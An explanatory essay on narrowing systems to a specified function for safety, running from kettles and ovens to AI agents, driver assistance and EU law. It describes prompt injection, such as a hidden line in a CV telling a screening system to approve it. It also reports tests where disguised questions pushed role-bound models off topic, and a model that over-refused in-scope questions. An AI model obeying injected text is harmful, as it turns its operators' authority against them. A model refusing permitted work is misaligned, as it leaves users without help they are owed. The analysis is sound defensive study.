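# Narrow functional scoping as a safety property, from appliances to AI agents

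## What functional scoping is and when it counts as a safety property

Functional scoping is the practice of restricting a system to a specified function to make it safer. An electric kettle is a simple example, since its vessel, heating element and switch can heat water and do almost nothing else. A general-purpose AI model, by contrast, has learned from broad data and can perform many tasks. A kitchen assistant that runs on such a model may look as narrow as the kettle to a customer if its maker has told it to discuss only recipes. But the model can probably also write a computer program quite well, and only the maker's instruction prevents it from doing so.

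Makers of appliances and industrial controls have long given their products narrow functions to keep them safe, and designers of AI products now try to do the same. They start by defining what the system should do, for whom and under what conditions. Writing down this intended function does not ensure that the system keeps to it, and a system that does keep to it may still hurt someone.

### Three kinds of limit

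A kettle stays in scope through lack of ability, because it has no parts for doing anything else. A locked door is a limit by enforcement. A person in the corridor is able to walk into the room, but the locked door stops them, so the limit depends on the lock and the people who hold keys. A warning label is a limit by instruction. The owner of a kettle labeled "Do not immerse in water" can still immerse it, and the label works only on people who read and heed it.

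Most products combine these limits. A kettle usually also has a thermal cut-out that switches off the element if the kettle boils dry, and appliance standards classify control software by what its failure could cause. To find out which limits a product's safety depends on, its maker has to check, for each hazard, which limit would still stop it if the others were gone.

### How a general-purpose model becomes a recipe assistant

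The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes general-purpose AI systems as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then summarise text, generate images or write code. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a supermarket that wants a recipe app takes an existing model and narrows it. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) observes that today's domain-specific models are typically general models with some extra training, though there are notable exceptions.

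That extra training is called fine-tuning. It trains an existing model on a smaller set of examples, here perhaps a few thousand good conversations about cooking. A cheaper method is the system prompt, text that the product's maker places before every conversation. It may state the assistant's role, list what to answer and what to refuse, and supply a stock reply for everything else. A system prompt limits the assistant by instruction and leaves the model itself unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the model, but a model that has learned to decline programming questions may still be able to answer them.

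The assistant becomes an agent once it pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, which are programs or services such as a database or a payment service. To plan a week of dinners, it might search recipe sites, check the shop's stock and place an order. Its limits can now differ from tool to tool. The model may be able to write a valid payment order, but the assistant cannot pay unless someone has connected it to a payment service. If it is connected, a separate program can refuse any payment above a set sum. This follows the principle of least privilege, which gives each component only the authority its task needs.

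Tools also bring in text that strangers have written, and an agent may take some of that text as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it for interview. A recipe page could carry a hidden line about the shopping order in the same way. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes the weakness to the models themselves, which do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Current defences try to add that distinction. The NCSC compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into using its authority.

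Defences have improved, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records that the success rate of prompt-injection attacks fell over time. The NCSC still advises reducing the risk and the damage rather than hoping for a complete fix, and considering whether a language model suits the job at all if the remaining risk is intolerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. The difficulty is acute for limits set by instruction, because the maker's rule and the attacker's conflicting instruction both reach the model as text.

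### Reachable, permitted and hazardous behaviour

Let R be the set of behaviours a system can reach, P the set that its intended function permits, and H the set of hazardous behaviours. Scoping makes the system safe if

R ⊆ P and P ∩ H = ∅.

The system then cannot reach a hazard, because everything it can do is within what its function permits, and nothing permitted is hazardous. Either condition can fail. If R extends beyond P, there is a leak, meaning the system can act outside its intended function in ways the limit was meant to prevent. If P overlaps H, there is a hazard inside the scope, and the system can do harm while doing what its designers specified, just as a kettle that only boils water can scald a child.

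A real kitchen assistant had this problem in 2023, when customers of the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave began typing household products into its bot for turning leftover ingredients into recipes. *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe that would create chlorine gas* (The Guardian, 2023) reports that the bot proposed a mocktail containing bleach and an "aromatic water mix" that would produce chlorine gas. Both were recipes, so an instruction to discuss only recipes would not have blocked them. A spokesperson regretted that a small minority had used the tool "inappropriately and not for its intended purpose". By the time of the report, the app carried a warning telling users to rely on their own judgement.

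Whether the chlorine drink was a leak depends on where one draws P. If the function was to make a recipe from whatever the customer typed, the hazard was inside the scope. If it was to make a recipe from edible ingredients, the drink was a leak, and the firm had let customers type anything without enough checks to enforce the narrower function. The spokesperson's defence and the repairs both relied on the narrower reading. Business Insider's *A supermarket experimented with AI to generate meal ideas for leftovers* (2023) reports that the same dangerous ingredients soon produced an error message, although the bot still suggested a "toothpaste beef pasta". According to Museum of Failure's *AI Meal Planner*, programmers replaced the free text with a fixed list of real supermarket items, which is a much tighter limit provided the list excludes cleaning products.

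Leaks can also be harmless. In 2026 Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reported that developers had got Pepper, the ordering bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, to write Python code, and that one of them had connected it to a coding tool. One lawyer compared this to taking too many free cheese samples. In a statement on longform.social, a Chipotle spokesperson called a viral post about the bot doctored and denied that Pepper can code at all. If Gizmodo's account is right, the behaviour was outside P but far from H.

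So the two conditions together are enough for safety but stricter than safety requires. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) defend this strictness in *OffTopicEval*, arguing that an agent that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control, and that the lapse is a warning of more serious ones. That inference is reasonable when a single system prompt guards against both harmless and dangerous lapses, but much weaker when a separate barrier blocks the dangerous actions.

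Lei and colleagues' experiment is close to a direct test of the "only recipes" design. They used system prompts to give each model 21 narrow roles, such as a bank helper or a medical scheduler, and then asked it questions within the role, plain off-topic exam questions, and the same exam questions disguised to look relevant. Llama-3.3 (70B), a model with downloadable weights, accepted 99.6% of the in-scope questions. It refused about 70% of the plain off-topic ones and 4% of the disguised ones. Claude Opus 4.1, among the strongest models of 2025, refused about 95% of both. Lei and colleagues caution that even a high score does not establish that a model will stay in role, and they show another disguise that got a leading model to answer a coding question.

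### The computer-science meaning of "safety property"

In computer science the term "safety property" has an exact meaning, which is weaker than the everyday one. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. The property holds for the program if the set contains all the program's executions, which is the condition R ⊆ P again. A safety property stipulates that some "bad thing" never happens. Write σᵢ for the first i states of an execution σ. Then P is a safety property if

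for every σ ∉ P there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β.

Any violation therefore happens at an identifiable point, and nothing that follows can undo it.

The "bad thing" that a safety property rules out need not be dangerous. Alpern and Schneider give the example of first-come-first-served, where the bad thing is serving a request ahead of an earlier one. By the same standard, "the assistant never discusses anything but recipes" is a safety property if "recipe" is defined exactly, even when the recipes are poisonous. A scope limit makes people safer only if P is also free of hazards.

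The counterpart of safety is liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens, such as every recipe request eventually getting an answer. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A complete specification of the kitchen assistant therefore has a safety part and a liveness part, and scoping supplies only the safety part, which states what must never happen.

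The distinction helps determine which rules a monitor can enforce. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that observe a system step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has access only to the current execution so far, not to its future or to alternative executions, and it must reject a bad execution after finitely many steps. It can therefore enforce only safety properties. For example, it can enforce a ban on sending messages after reading a file by recording whether the system has read a file and, if so, halting any attempt to send. It can also enforce access control, which restricts who may perform which operation on which object.

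A ban on leaking information does not count as a safety property, because whether an output reveals a secret depends partly on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and no single execution contains that information. Designers who want such a ban must enforce a stricter rule that implies it, which also blocks some harmless behaviour.

The monitors that Schneider describes also need a computable yes-or-no test for each step. "Never pay more than fifty dollars" provides one, but "Never leave the subject of recipes" does not, because a question about the history of bread might or might not count as being about recipes. For the second rule, the designer has to use a filter or another model that guesses. Wrong guesses are either leaks, which allow something out of scope, or false blocks, which refuse something within scope.

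### When a limit is durable

R can grow after testing, because a worn part or an attacker may enlarge what the system can reach. A limit is durable if R stays within P under faults, misuse, attack and change. Faults are failures of the system's own parts, such as switch contacts that weld shut. Misuse is use the maker did not intend, and it is often not malicious. An attack is a deliberate effort to defeat the limit by someone who tries another way after failing. Change covers repairs, updates, new connections and new surroundings.

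A kettle's inability to write software survives all four. But a kettle can overheat if its switch sticks, so it needs a cut-out. A locked door keeps out careless visitors but fails when someone adds a second entrance. A label can fail simply because someone isn't paying attention. This ranking doesn't hold in every case, since a good lock is more useful than an inability that will end with the next software update.

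Limits set by instruction can also weaken during a conversation. In another test by Lei and colleagues, models acting as a human-resources helper first answered one disguised off-topic question. Llama-3.3 refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions before that lapse and 53% after it. Two of the five models, Gemma-3 (27B) and Mistral (24B), still refused almost all plain questions, but all five refused disguised ones less often.

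### What a small permitted set buys, and what it costs

If P is small, designers can list the hazards in it. A kettle can scald, burn, give a shock or start a fire, and it has few other hazards. Tests can cover a kettle that is full, empty, tilted or left on. A precise function also makes responsibility clearer, because others can judge whether the maker specified something dangerous or the user went outside the specification. Pak'nSave's appeal to an "intended purpose" was weak because it lacked that precision.

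Michaud and colleagues suggest similar advantages for narrow AI: fewer dangerous capabilities, and models that are easier to understand and verify. They offer these as reasons to study narrow systems but do not test them in their experiments. The advantages also depend on R being small, and a system prompt shrinks P but leaves the model's abilities as broad as before. A tester of the kitchen assistant can sample the recipe questions fairly well but must also cover questions on every other subject, a space that Lei and colleagues call too vast to test in full. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an "evaluation gap" for general-purpose AI, meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict behaviour in real use.

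A narrowly scoped system cannot respond to what its designers did not foresee. Suppose a user tells the recipe assistant that a guest's throat is swelling after eating satay. An assistant that keeps strictly to recipes will decline to discuss it, unless whoever wrote P thought of allergic reactions. Tightening a rule never breaks a safety property, as Schneider notes, but a tighter rule may forbid acceptable behaviour, and in the limiting case it forbids everything. A system that does nothing satisfies every safety property but never does anything good, as the newsletter Computer Things points out. In the role-keeping tests, Mistral (24B) refused 99.9% of the plain off-topic questions in English, but it also refused about 27% of the questions it was meant to answer.

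## Writing down the function, its conditions of use and its foreseeable misuse

A scope statement defines P, the behaviour that a system's function permits. Its author decides what the system does, who uses it, under what conditions, and what it is not for, then works out how people are likely to use it differently. Without one, the maker and its critics can each choose, after an accident, the reading of P that suits them, as happened with Pak'nSave's recipe bot.

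### From a function to a list of hazards

Machinery designers have an established procedure for this work, set out in ISO 12100, the international standard for designing safe machines. They first define the machine's limits, meaning its uses and users, the space it needs and how long its parts will last. They then identify hazards, estimate the risk from each and reduce the risks that are too high. The written part of this procedure, adapted to products in general, has six steps, shown here for a kettle.

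1. State the function as an action with a result: the kettle heats up to 1.7 litres of water to boiling point and switches off.
2. Name the users and anyone else nearby: adults use it, and small children may be in the room.
3. Describe the operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is supposed to work: indoors, on a level surface, on its own base.
4. List the excluded uses: heating milk or soup.
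5. List foreseeable misuse: someone switches it on empty, overfills it or heats soup anyway.
6. List the hazards inside the scope: boiling water scalds, even when everyone follows the instructions.

ISO 12100 limits foreseeable misuse to uses that the designer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. Designers should consider carelessness, reflex reactions when something goes wrong, the temptation to take the easiest route, and pressure to keep a machine running. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, likewise describes human failure as "normal and predictable" in its guidance to companies on managing it.

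Moon, in a webinar hosted by Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, gives typical rates of human error. People choose the wrong one of several similar switches about once in 200 attempts, and slip in a routine task that needs concentration once in 50 to 100. Nine in ten people fail to act correctly one minute into an emergency. These figures are rough, but they show how poorly a limit works if it depends on attention. At one slip per 100 uses, a product used a thousand times a day will produce about ten slips a day.

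This is the main reason that, under ISO 12100, designers first try to design the hazard out, then guard against what remains, and only then warn users about whatever is left. A kettle's designer can shorten the cord to keep it out of a child's reach, fit a locking lid that holds back most of the water if the kettle tips, and print a warning about steam. The designer may not rely on the warning where a better cord or lid was possible. This order roughly follows the three kinds of limit, with lack of ability first, enforcement second and instruction last.

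### How often the specification is at fault

The best-known evidence on the consequences of a bad specification comes from an HSE study of 34 incidents in which control systems failed, 12 covered in detail and 22 in summary. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, an article for facilities managers, gives the share of incidents by primary cause. The counts below are those shares applied to the total of 34.

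| Where the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Specification and design together account for about three-fifths of the incidents, so most of these systems were faulty before they were installed. The figures do not give the chance that a bad specification will cause an accident, because HSE studied only systems that had failed. The sample is also so small that, even if it were random, the true share for specification could be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. Hindsight probably inflates that share, since after an accident an investigator can nearly always name something the specification should have mentioned.

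HSE's *Out of control* (2003) reprints the 1995 analysis unchanged, and the regulator maintains that its lessons still apply despite substantial advances in control technology. None of the lessons concerns language models, but the typical mistake easily applies to them. O'Reilly's *Control*, a chapter from the accident casebook *What Went Wrong?*, describes a site that used its water supply for firefighting and had a low-pressure alarm so that staff could switch to another source. When someone shut off the supply by mistake, water trapped in the pipe kept the pressure up, so the alarm did not sound. The alarm worked as specified, but its designers had specified that it should detect low pressure when they wanted it to detect that there was no water.

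### Purpose in law

Product law also attaches duties to a stated purpose. The European Union's main law on AI, the AI Act, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The provider is usually the firm that develops the system or puts its name on it. Advertisements and sales statements count as evidence of the purpose, as do instructions and technical documents, so a firm cannot safely advertise a use that its manual excludes.

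The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Interaction with other systems is an addition to the machinery tradition, and it matters for agents because the user who misuses a booking service may be another company's software.

Both terms matter most for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or triage emergency patients. Their providers must assess the risks of intended use and of foreseeable misuse. They must then reduce those risks in nearly the same order as ISO 12100, first through design as far as technically feasible, then through controls, and finally through information and training.

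The Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Whether a provider already owes these high-risk duties in December 2026 depends on whether the postponement is adopted.

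Whether medical device law applies to a product has long depended on the product's purpose. In both the EU and the United States, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. US law excludes software for a hospital's administrative support, including appointment schedules. If a booking assistant and a symptom checker ran on the same model, normally only the symptom checker would be a device. A disclaimer alone does not decide the question, because US regulators may infer the intended use from a product's design and from how the firm sells it.

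A general-purpose model fits badly into this scheme because it has no single purpose. Its maker could list tutoring, programming, translation and many other uses, but then the stated purpose would include nearly everything the model can do, and nobody could finish listing the hazards within its scope. "Misuse" would also lose most of its meaning, since few uses would fall outside the purpose.

The EU's legislators responded by dividing the work. A model's maker must document the model and tell firms that build on it about its capabilities and limitations, and makers of the most powerful models must also assess large-scale risks. The firm that builds a product with the model states the product's intended purpose, and a firm that later changes that purpose can take on a provider's duties. The people who know the users best therefore write the scope statement, though they may know much less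 than the model's maker about what the model can do.

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, describes an assistant in clinical trial software that exists only to answer questions about configuration and documents, but that users can still ask to recommend a treatment. Zhou treats any advice beyond the declared function as a risk, even if it is correct, because it may breach regulation or professional rules. On this approach, the product's scope statement has to name uses that the model makes possible but the product does not need. If the statement mentions only configuration questions, testers have no reason to ask the assistant about treatment.

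### An operating domain in the manual: Tesla's Autopilot

Driver assistance shows what can happen when a maker carefully defines an operating domain but relies on users to stay within it. Tesla's Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead. It is a "Level 2" system, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises and remains responsible.

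Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that Autosteer is intended for controlled-access highways, which vehicles join and leave only by ramps, unless a separate city-streets feature is also running. Drivers must keep their hands on the wheel and watch the road. To enforce these conditions, the car checked for signs that the driver was engaged, gave warnings, and prevented Autosteer from starting in some conditions, but it left the choice of road largely to the driver.

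The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating in August 2021 after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sets aside 489 of them, for example because the data were insufficient or another vehicle was at fault. The other 467 fell into three groups:

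- In 211, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to respond to.
- In 145, the car left the road in low traction, such as on wet surfaces, which was outside Tesla's recommendations.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident.

The regulator found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse played an apparent role.

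The clearest finding in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) is driver inattention. Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been in view in 109 frontal crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. In a set of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet the drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on their engagement.

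Those checks had the same weakness as the water alarm. Before the recall, the car judged engagement largely by how much turning force the driver's hands put on the wheel. That force is evidence that the driver's hands are on the wheel, but only weak evidence that the driver is watching the road. The check was also lax about hands. On a drive that ended in an earlier fatal crash at Williston, Florida, Autopilot ran for 37 minutes and registered force on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents and issues recommendations.

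NHTSA also criticised Autosteer for resisting when a driver tried to adjust the steering and then switching off, whereas rival systems allowed the adjustment and resumed. It criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control, while rivals used names with words like "assist". The regulator called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with such a permissive system.

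Tesla's cars report crashes automatically mainly when an airbag or similar device deploys, which happens in a minority of police-reported crashes, and most rivals learn of crashes only when customers complain. NHTSA therefore relied on the circumstances of each crash rather than a simple comparison of crash counts. Those circumstances show that predictable misuse occurred and that the checks did not stop it. The investigation did not measure how dangerous Autopilot is per mile compared with rival systems or ordinary driving, so it does not establish whether Autopilot caused more crashes than it prevented.

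Tesla never accepted the regulator's analysis, writing in its filing that it was "not concurring" and had chosen a voluntary recall to resolve the investigation. It stressed that the driver is the operator of the vehicle at all times, and conceded only that in certain circumstances the controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla's notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, also places the fault with the driver. The argument has some merit, since these drivers had agreed to supervise and did not. But a maker who can predict a particular misuse has already completed step five of the procedure, and the next question, under the order of risk reduction, is what the maker did about it beyond issuing an instruction.

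The December 2023 recall covered 2,031,220 vehicles and consisted of a software update. The update made warnings more prominent, made Autosteer easier to switch on and off, and suspended drivers from using it if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. It also added checks for use outside controlled-access highways. These checks would be unnecessary if the update had restricted Autosteer to those highways, so drivers could still use it outside its stated domain, with more supervision than before.

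NHTSA (2025) lists 1,982,431 vehicles, or 97.6%, as having received the update by October 2024. In April 2024 the regulator opened a second inquiry into whether the update was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and concerns from preliminary tests. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it. A limit that the user can switch off is close to an instruction, even when software carries it out.

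Fatal crashes with Tesla's driver assistance switched on have continued. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, reports that a 2024 Model Y left an interstate highway in Missouri and that Tesla's filing recorded the system as engaged. The system being engaged does not show what caused the crash. But the crash happened on the type of road Autosteer is for, so restricting the system to highways would not have prevented it.

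### An operating domain in the software: Ford's BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise has a hands-free mode that works only on mapped, Ford-approved highways. The car uses its location to block the mode elsewhere. NTSB investigators praised this restriction because it does not rely on drivers to comply, and they had asked six other carmakers for such safeguards in 2017. A camera also tracks the driver's gaze. The highway restriction does not cover a second mode, which requires hands on the wheel and runs on most roads with suitable lane markings.

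Even so, crashes involving two of these cars killed three people within ten days in early 2024. Both cars were in hands-free mode. In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a car that had stopped in the centre lane. In Philadelphia, another travelling at about 72 mph through a 45-mph work zone hit two stationary cars. The map had correctly limited hands-free mode to approved roads, but the stationary cars were on those roads, within the system's permitted scope.

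Part of that hazard came from a known design choice. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford wanted to prevent sudden braking for signs and bridges that the sensors might mistake for cars. But the hands-free mode runs at up to 80 mph, and the owner's manual does not specifically mention the 65-mph cut-off. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation to respond reliably to a stationary car when the driver is travelling at high speed at night. Drivers could therefore use the hands-free mode between 65 and 80 mph, where their own attention was the main protection against hitting a stationary vehicle.

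The camera did not ensure that the drivers paid that attention. The San Antonio driver glanced at the road three times in the last five seconds, for a total of one second, and each glance reset the warning timer. The Philadelphia driver, who was impaired by alcohol, was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators repeated that posture in a similar car, the camera recorded the test driver as looking through the windshield.

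The NTSB's main remedies would define BlueCruise's operating domain more finely. It recommended that Ford keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running and set speeding tolerances that account for the system's capabilities and the road's complexity. The work zone had counted as an ordinary stretch of approved highway. Explaining the system further to drivers would probably have helped little, since investigators found that unfamiliarity with it played no part in either crash.

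### A scope statement for a hospital appointment assistant

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that runs on a general-purpose model and lets patients arrange appointments by chat. A first draft of its scope statement might read:

> The assistant helps patients manage their appointments and answers related questions. It should be safe and helpful and must not give medical advice.

Two testers could read the same conversation and disagree about whether the assistant had kept to this draft. "Eat nothing after midnight" is related to an appointment for a scan and may also be medical advice. A man asking about his wife's appointment may or may not count as one of the "patients". The draft also omits what the assistant should do if the booking database fails, or if someone mentions chest pain while choosing a time. The following version gives testers something to check.

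| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Function | Book, move or cancel outpatient appointments at three named clinics. Show the date, time, place and the clinic's current preparation leaflet, word for word. |
| Users | Patients aged 18 or over, logged in to the hospital's website and acting for themselves. |
| Operating domain | Text chat in English on that website, while the booking database is responding. At other times, show the clinic's phone number and change nothing. |
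| Excluded uses | Interpreting symptoms or test results, advising on medicines, ranking patients by urgency, handling another person's appointments, and any task not listed under "Function". |
| Response to an excluded request | Show a fixed message with the clinic's phone number. If the patient mentions a symptom on the hospital's emergency list, show the emergency number before anything else. |
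| Foreseeable misuse | A patient describes chest pain while booking. A parent books for a child through the parent's own account. A patient asks whether to stop a blood thinner before a procedure. Someone books four slots to keep their options open. |
| Hazards inside the scope | The assistant cancels the wrong appointment, moves a cancer follow-up to a dangerously late date, or shows an outdated leaflet. |

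Each listed misuse and hazard then needs a measure, chosen in the order used in machinery safety. For the late cancer follow-up, the hospital can design the hazard out by giving the assistant no means of moving appointments that a clinic has marked as urgent. For other follow-ups, the booking database can reject any date later than the one the clinic has set, whatever the assistant requests. The last measure is a confirmation message that asks the patient to check the new date. A tester can check the first two measures exactly by requesting a forbidden change and seeing whether the appointment moves.

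The exclusions also have legal consequences. Arranging appointments is administrative work, but if the hospital later used the assistant to sort emergency patients by urgency, the assistant would fall into one of the EU's high-risk categories, and the US exclusion for appointment schedules would no longer cover it.

Some lines remain hard to test. The blood-thinner question is manageable because the assistant can show the whole leaflet and the phone number without adapting either to the patient. Emergency symptoms are harder because no list covers every phrasing. A patient may write "chest pain" or "it feels like someone is standing on me". The hospital can have nurses write several hundred such messages and set a maximum share that the assistant may miss. It should also limit false alarms, because a patient who sees the emergency number after mentioning an old knee injury will soon stop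 reading it.

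## Appliances: deciding which functions safety depends on

After a maker has listed a product's hazards, it has to decide which parts of the product will prevent each one. Makers of household appliances have done this for decades. A modern oven contains a small computer that may run the clock, the display, the heaters and a link to a phone app. Most of its software could fail without injuring anyone, so the maker identifies the few functions whose failure could cause injury and puts most of the safety work into those.

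### How the two standards fit together

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard IEC 60335-1 sets general safety requirements for household appliances, and companion standards adapt them to specific types, such as ovens and washing machines. IEC 60730-1 covers automatic controls such as thermostats and thermal cut-outs, and its Annex H covers electronic controls that prevent hazards.

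IEC's *Amendment 1* (2025) to the appliance standard names IEC 60730-1 as the standard for an appliance's automatic controls. According to *What Product Development Teams Need to Know* (2026), a guide from the testing company Intertek, Annex H sets out how well those controls must withstand faults but does not explicitly require a hazard or risk assessment. The appliance standard or the maker therefore has to determine which functions safety depends on.

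IEC standards are recommendations until a country gives them legal force. India adopted edition 6, the current edition of the appliance standard, without technical changes. Appliances sold there must conform to it, although a 2026 order extended the deadline, as ELP's *BIS Update Extension to Compulsory use of Standard Mark* (2026) explains. The foreword to the Indian version, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Household and Similar Electrical Appliances* (2024), cautions that compliance is "not in itself a complete guarantee" of safety, because a general standard cannot cover every detail of every appliance.

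### Tests in normal use, in abnormal use and with faults

Testers start with normal use. Under IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2024), the companion standard for ovens and hobs, they run an ordinary oven empty with the door closed, hold its centre at about 240 °C (220 °C if it has a fan), and check that the outside surfaces do not get too hot.

Abnormal tests simulate mistakes and bad luck. The 2025 amendment requires testers to connect direct-current supplies, such as batteries, the wrong way round, unless the appliance's construction prevents it. If a portable appliance relies on suction cups to stay upright, testers disable the cups in any combination, for example by sprinkling flour on the sloping test surface.

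Finally, testers introduce faults. Some appliances have a door or shutter that keeps hazardous light away from the user. The tester opens it and checks that the appliance no longer emits that light at a harmful level. If an electronic circuit provides this protection, the tester repeats the check while introducing specified component faults one at a time, and again under electromagnetic interference. If the circuit runs software, an assessor also examines whether the software can handle a list of faults in the computer it runs on.

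Testers introduce faults one at a time on the assumption that two independent faults will rarely occur together. The same assumption applies to simpler hardware. Where a part that people can touch connects to a live circuit through a protective component, the maker usually fits two of these components in series. The tester short-circuits each in turn, and the current through a person must stay within the limit both times.

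### Software classes A, B and C

Software needs a different treatment because its failures are harder to list than those of a resistor. The standards sort it by the consequences of failure, and IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2007), an official interpretation of the appliance standard, gives the rule in its plainest form:

- Class A software serves only the appliance's ordinary functions, and safety does not rely on it.
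- Class B software protects against a hazard, and its failure is dangerous only if there is another fault in the appliance.
- Class C software protects against a hazard, and its failure is dangerous by itself.

To apply the rule, a designer can imagine that a piece of software does the worst possible thing at the worst possible time while all the protective functions work. If nobody can get hurt, the software is class A. The designer then imagines each protective function failing in turn while everything else works. If someone can get hurt, that function's software is class C. If someone can get hurt only after another fault, it is class B.

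A control's class determines how much safety work it requires. Intertek's guide describes class A controls as needing no functional safety evaluation, though they must still not catch fire or give a shock. A class B control must tolerate one fault, and a class C control must tolerate a second as well, which generally means using two processing channels, or one reliable channel and an independent monitor. *Software Classes*, from the chipmaker Microchip, describes class B as the one that applies to most household appliances.

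Edition 6 of the appliance standard drops the names "class B" and "class C", and its software annex lists general and specific fault conditions instead. The control standard keeps the three classes, and engineers still use them.

### Checks on memory, clock and processor

Even correct protective software can fail if the chip it runs on is faulty. Class B and class C controllers therefore test their own hardware at start-up and while they run.

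The controller checks its program memory by calculating a checksum, a short number derived from all the stored code, and comparing it with the one the manufacturer saved. A changed bit in the code will almost always change the checksum. The controller checks its working memory by writing known patterns and reading them back, which reveals bits stuck at 0 or 1.

To check its clock, the controller needs an independent reference, often the mains supply. On a 50 Hz supply, 50 cycles should take one second. If the clock measures only half a second, it is running at half speed, and a ten-minute limit would last twenty minutes. To check the processor, the controller loads test values into its registers, the small stores that hold numbers during a calculation. A separate timer called a watchdog restarts the controller or shuts it down if the program stops sending a regular signal.

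When a check fails, the controller puts the appliance into a safe state. An oven disconnects its heaters, a spring closes its gas valve, and the display shows an error code. Switching everything off isn't always safe. A self-cleaning oven is still extremely hot when its heaters lose power, so its door must stay locked until it cools. A burner control may also lock itself out until someone resets it. IEC's *Automatic electrical controls* (2026), the standard for burner controls, has separate clauses on flame detectors and on resetting after a lock-out.

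These checks find broken hardware but not programming mistakes. If a programmer enters a limit of 500 °C where the specification calls for 300 °C, the checksum will still match. So assessors review how the maker specified, designed and tested the software, and how the maker tracks versions. They also insert faults into the hardware to see whether the maker predicted the consequences correctly.

### An oven, function by function

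The example here is a cooker with an electric self-cleaning oven and gas burners that light automatically. Software runs all the functions below, and the cut-out has its own processor and temperature sensor.

| Function | Worst failure of its software | What still prevents harm | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | The oven stays on after the meal is ready | The thermostat and the cut-out limit the temperature | A |
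| Thermostat | The heaters stay on | The cut-out disconnects them | A |
| Thermal cut-out | It does not act when the oven overheats | The thermostat, unless it has also failed | B |
| Self-cleaning door lock | The door unlocks during cleaning | Nothing | C |
| Gas burner control | The valve stays open without a flame | Nothing | C |

These classes apply only to this design. If the maker relied on the timer to end the cleaning cycle before the surrounding cupboards scorched, the timer would become a protective function. Similarly, under the 2025 amendment, a control that switches during the normal heating test does not have to meet the minimum number of operating cycles if the appliance remains safe with that control short-circuited or disabled.

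The oven overheats only if both the thermostat and the cut-out fail, so either one can prevent the accident. They belong to different classes because the maker has chosen to rely on the cut-out. The maker could have chosen the thermostat, but it is much easier to show that the cut-out works, because it only has to disconnect the heaters above a fixed temperature, while a thermostat has to follow recipes, fan settings and preheating.

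Many cut-outs need no software. A two-metal strip bends as it heats and opens the circuit, so it has no software class, and the maker tests it as a component. BSI's *Automatic electrical controls*, which covers thermal cut-outs and other temperature-sensing controls, describes the safety-related controls within its scope as "low complexity".

If the maker saves money by running the thermostat and the cut-out in one program on one chip, the program's class changes to C, because a single failure could then leave the heaters on and disable the cut-out. To use invented numbers, suppose the thermostat sticks on in one oven in 1,000 each year, and a separate cut-out fails to act one time in 1,000. About one oven in a million would then overheat each year. If both functions depend on the same chip or temperature sensor, one fault can cause both failures, and the rate could be hundreds of times higher.

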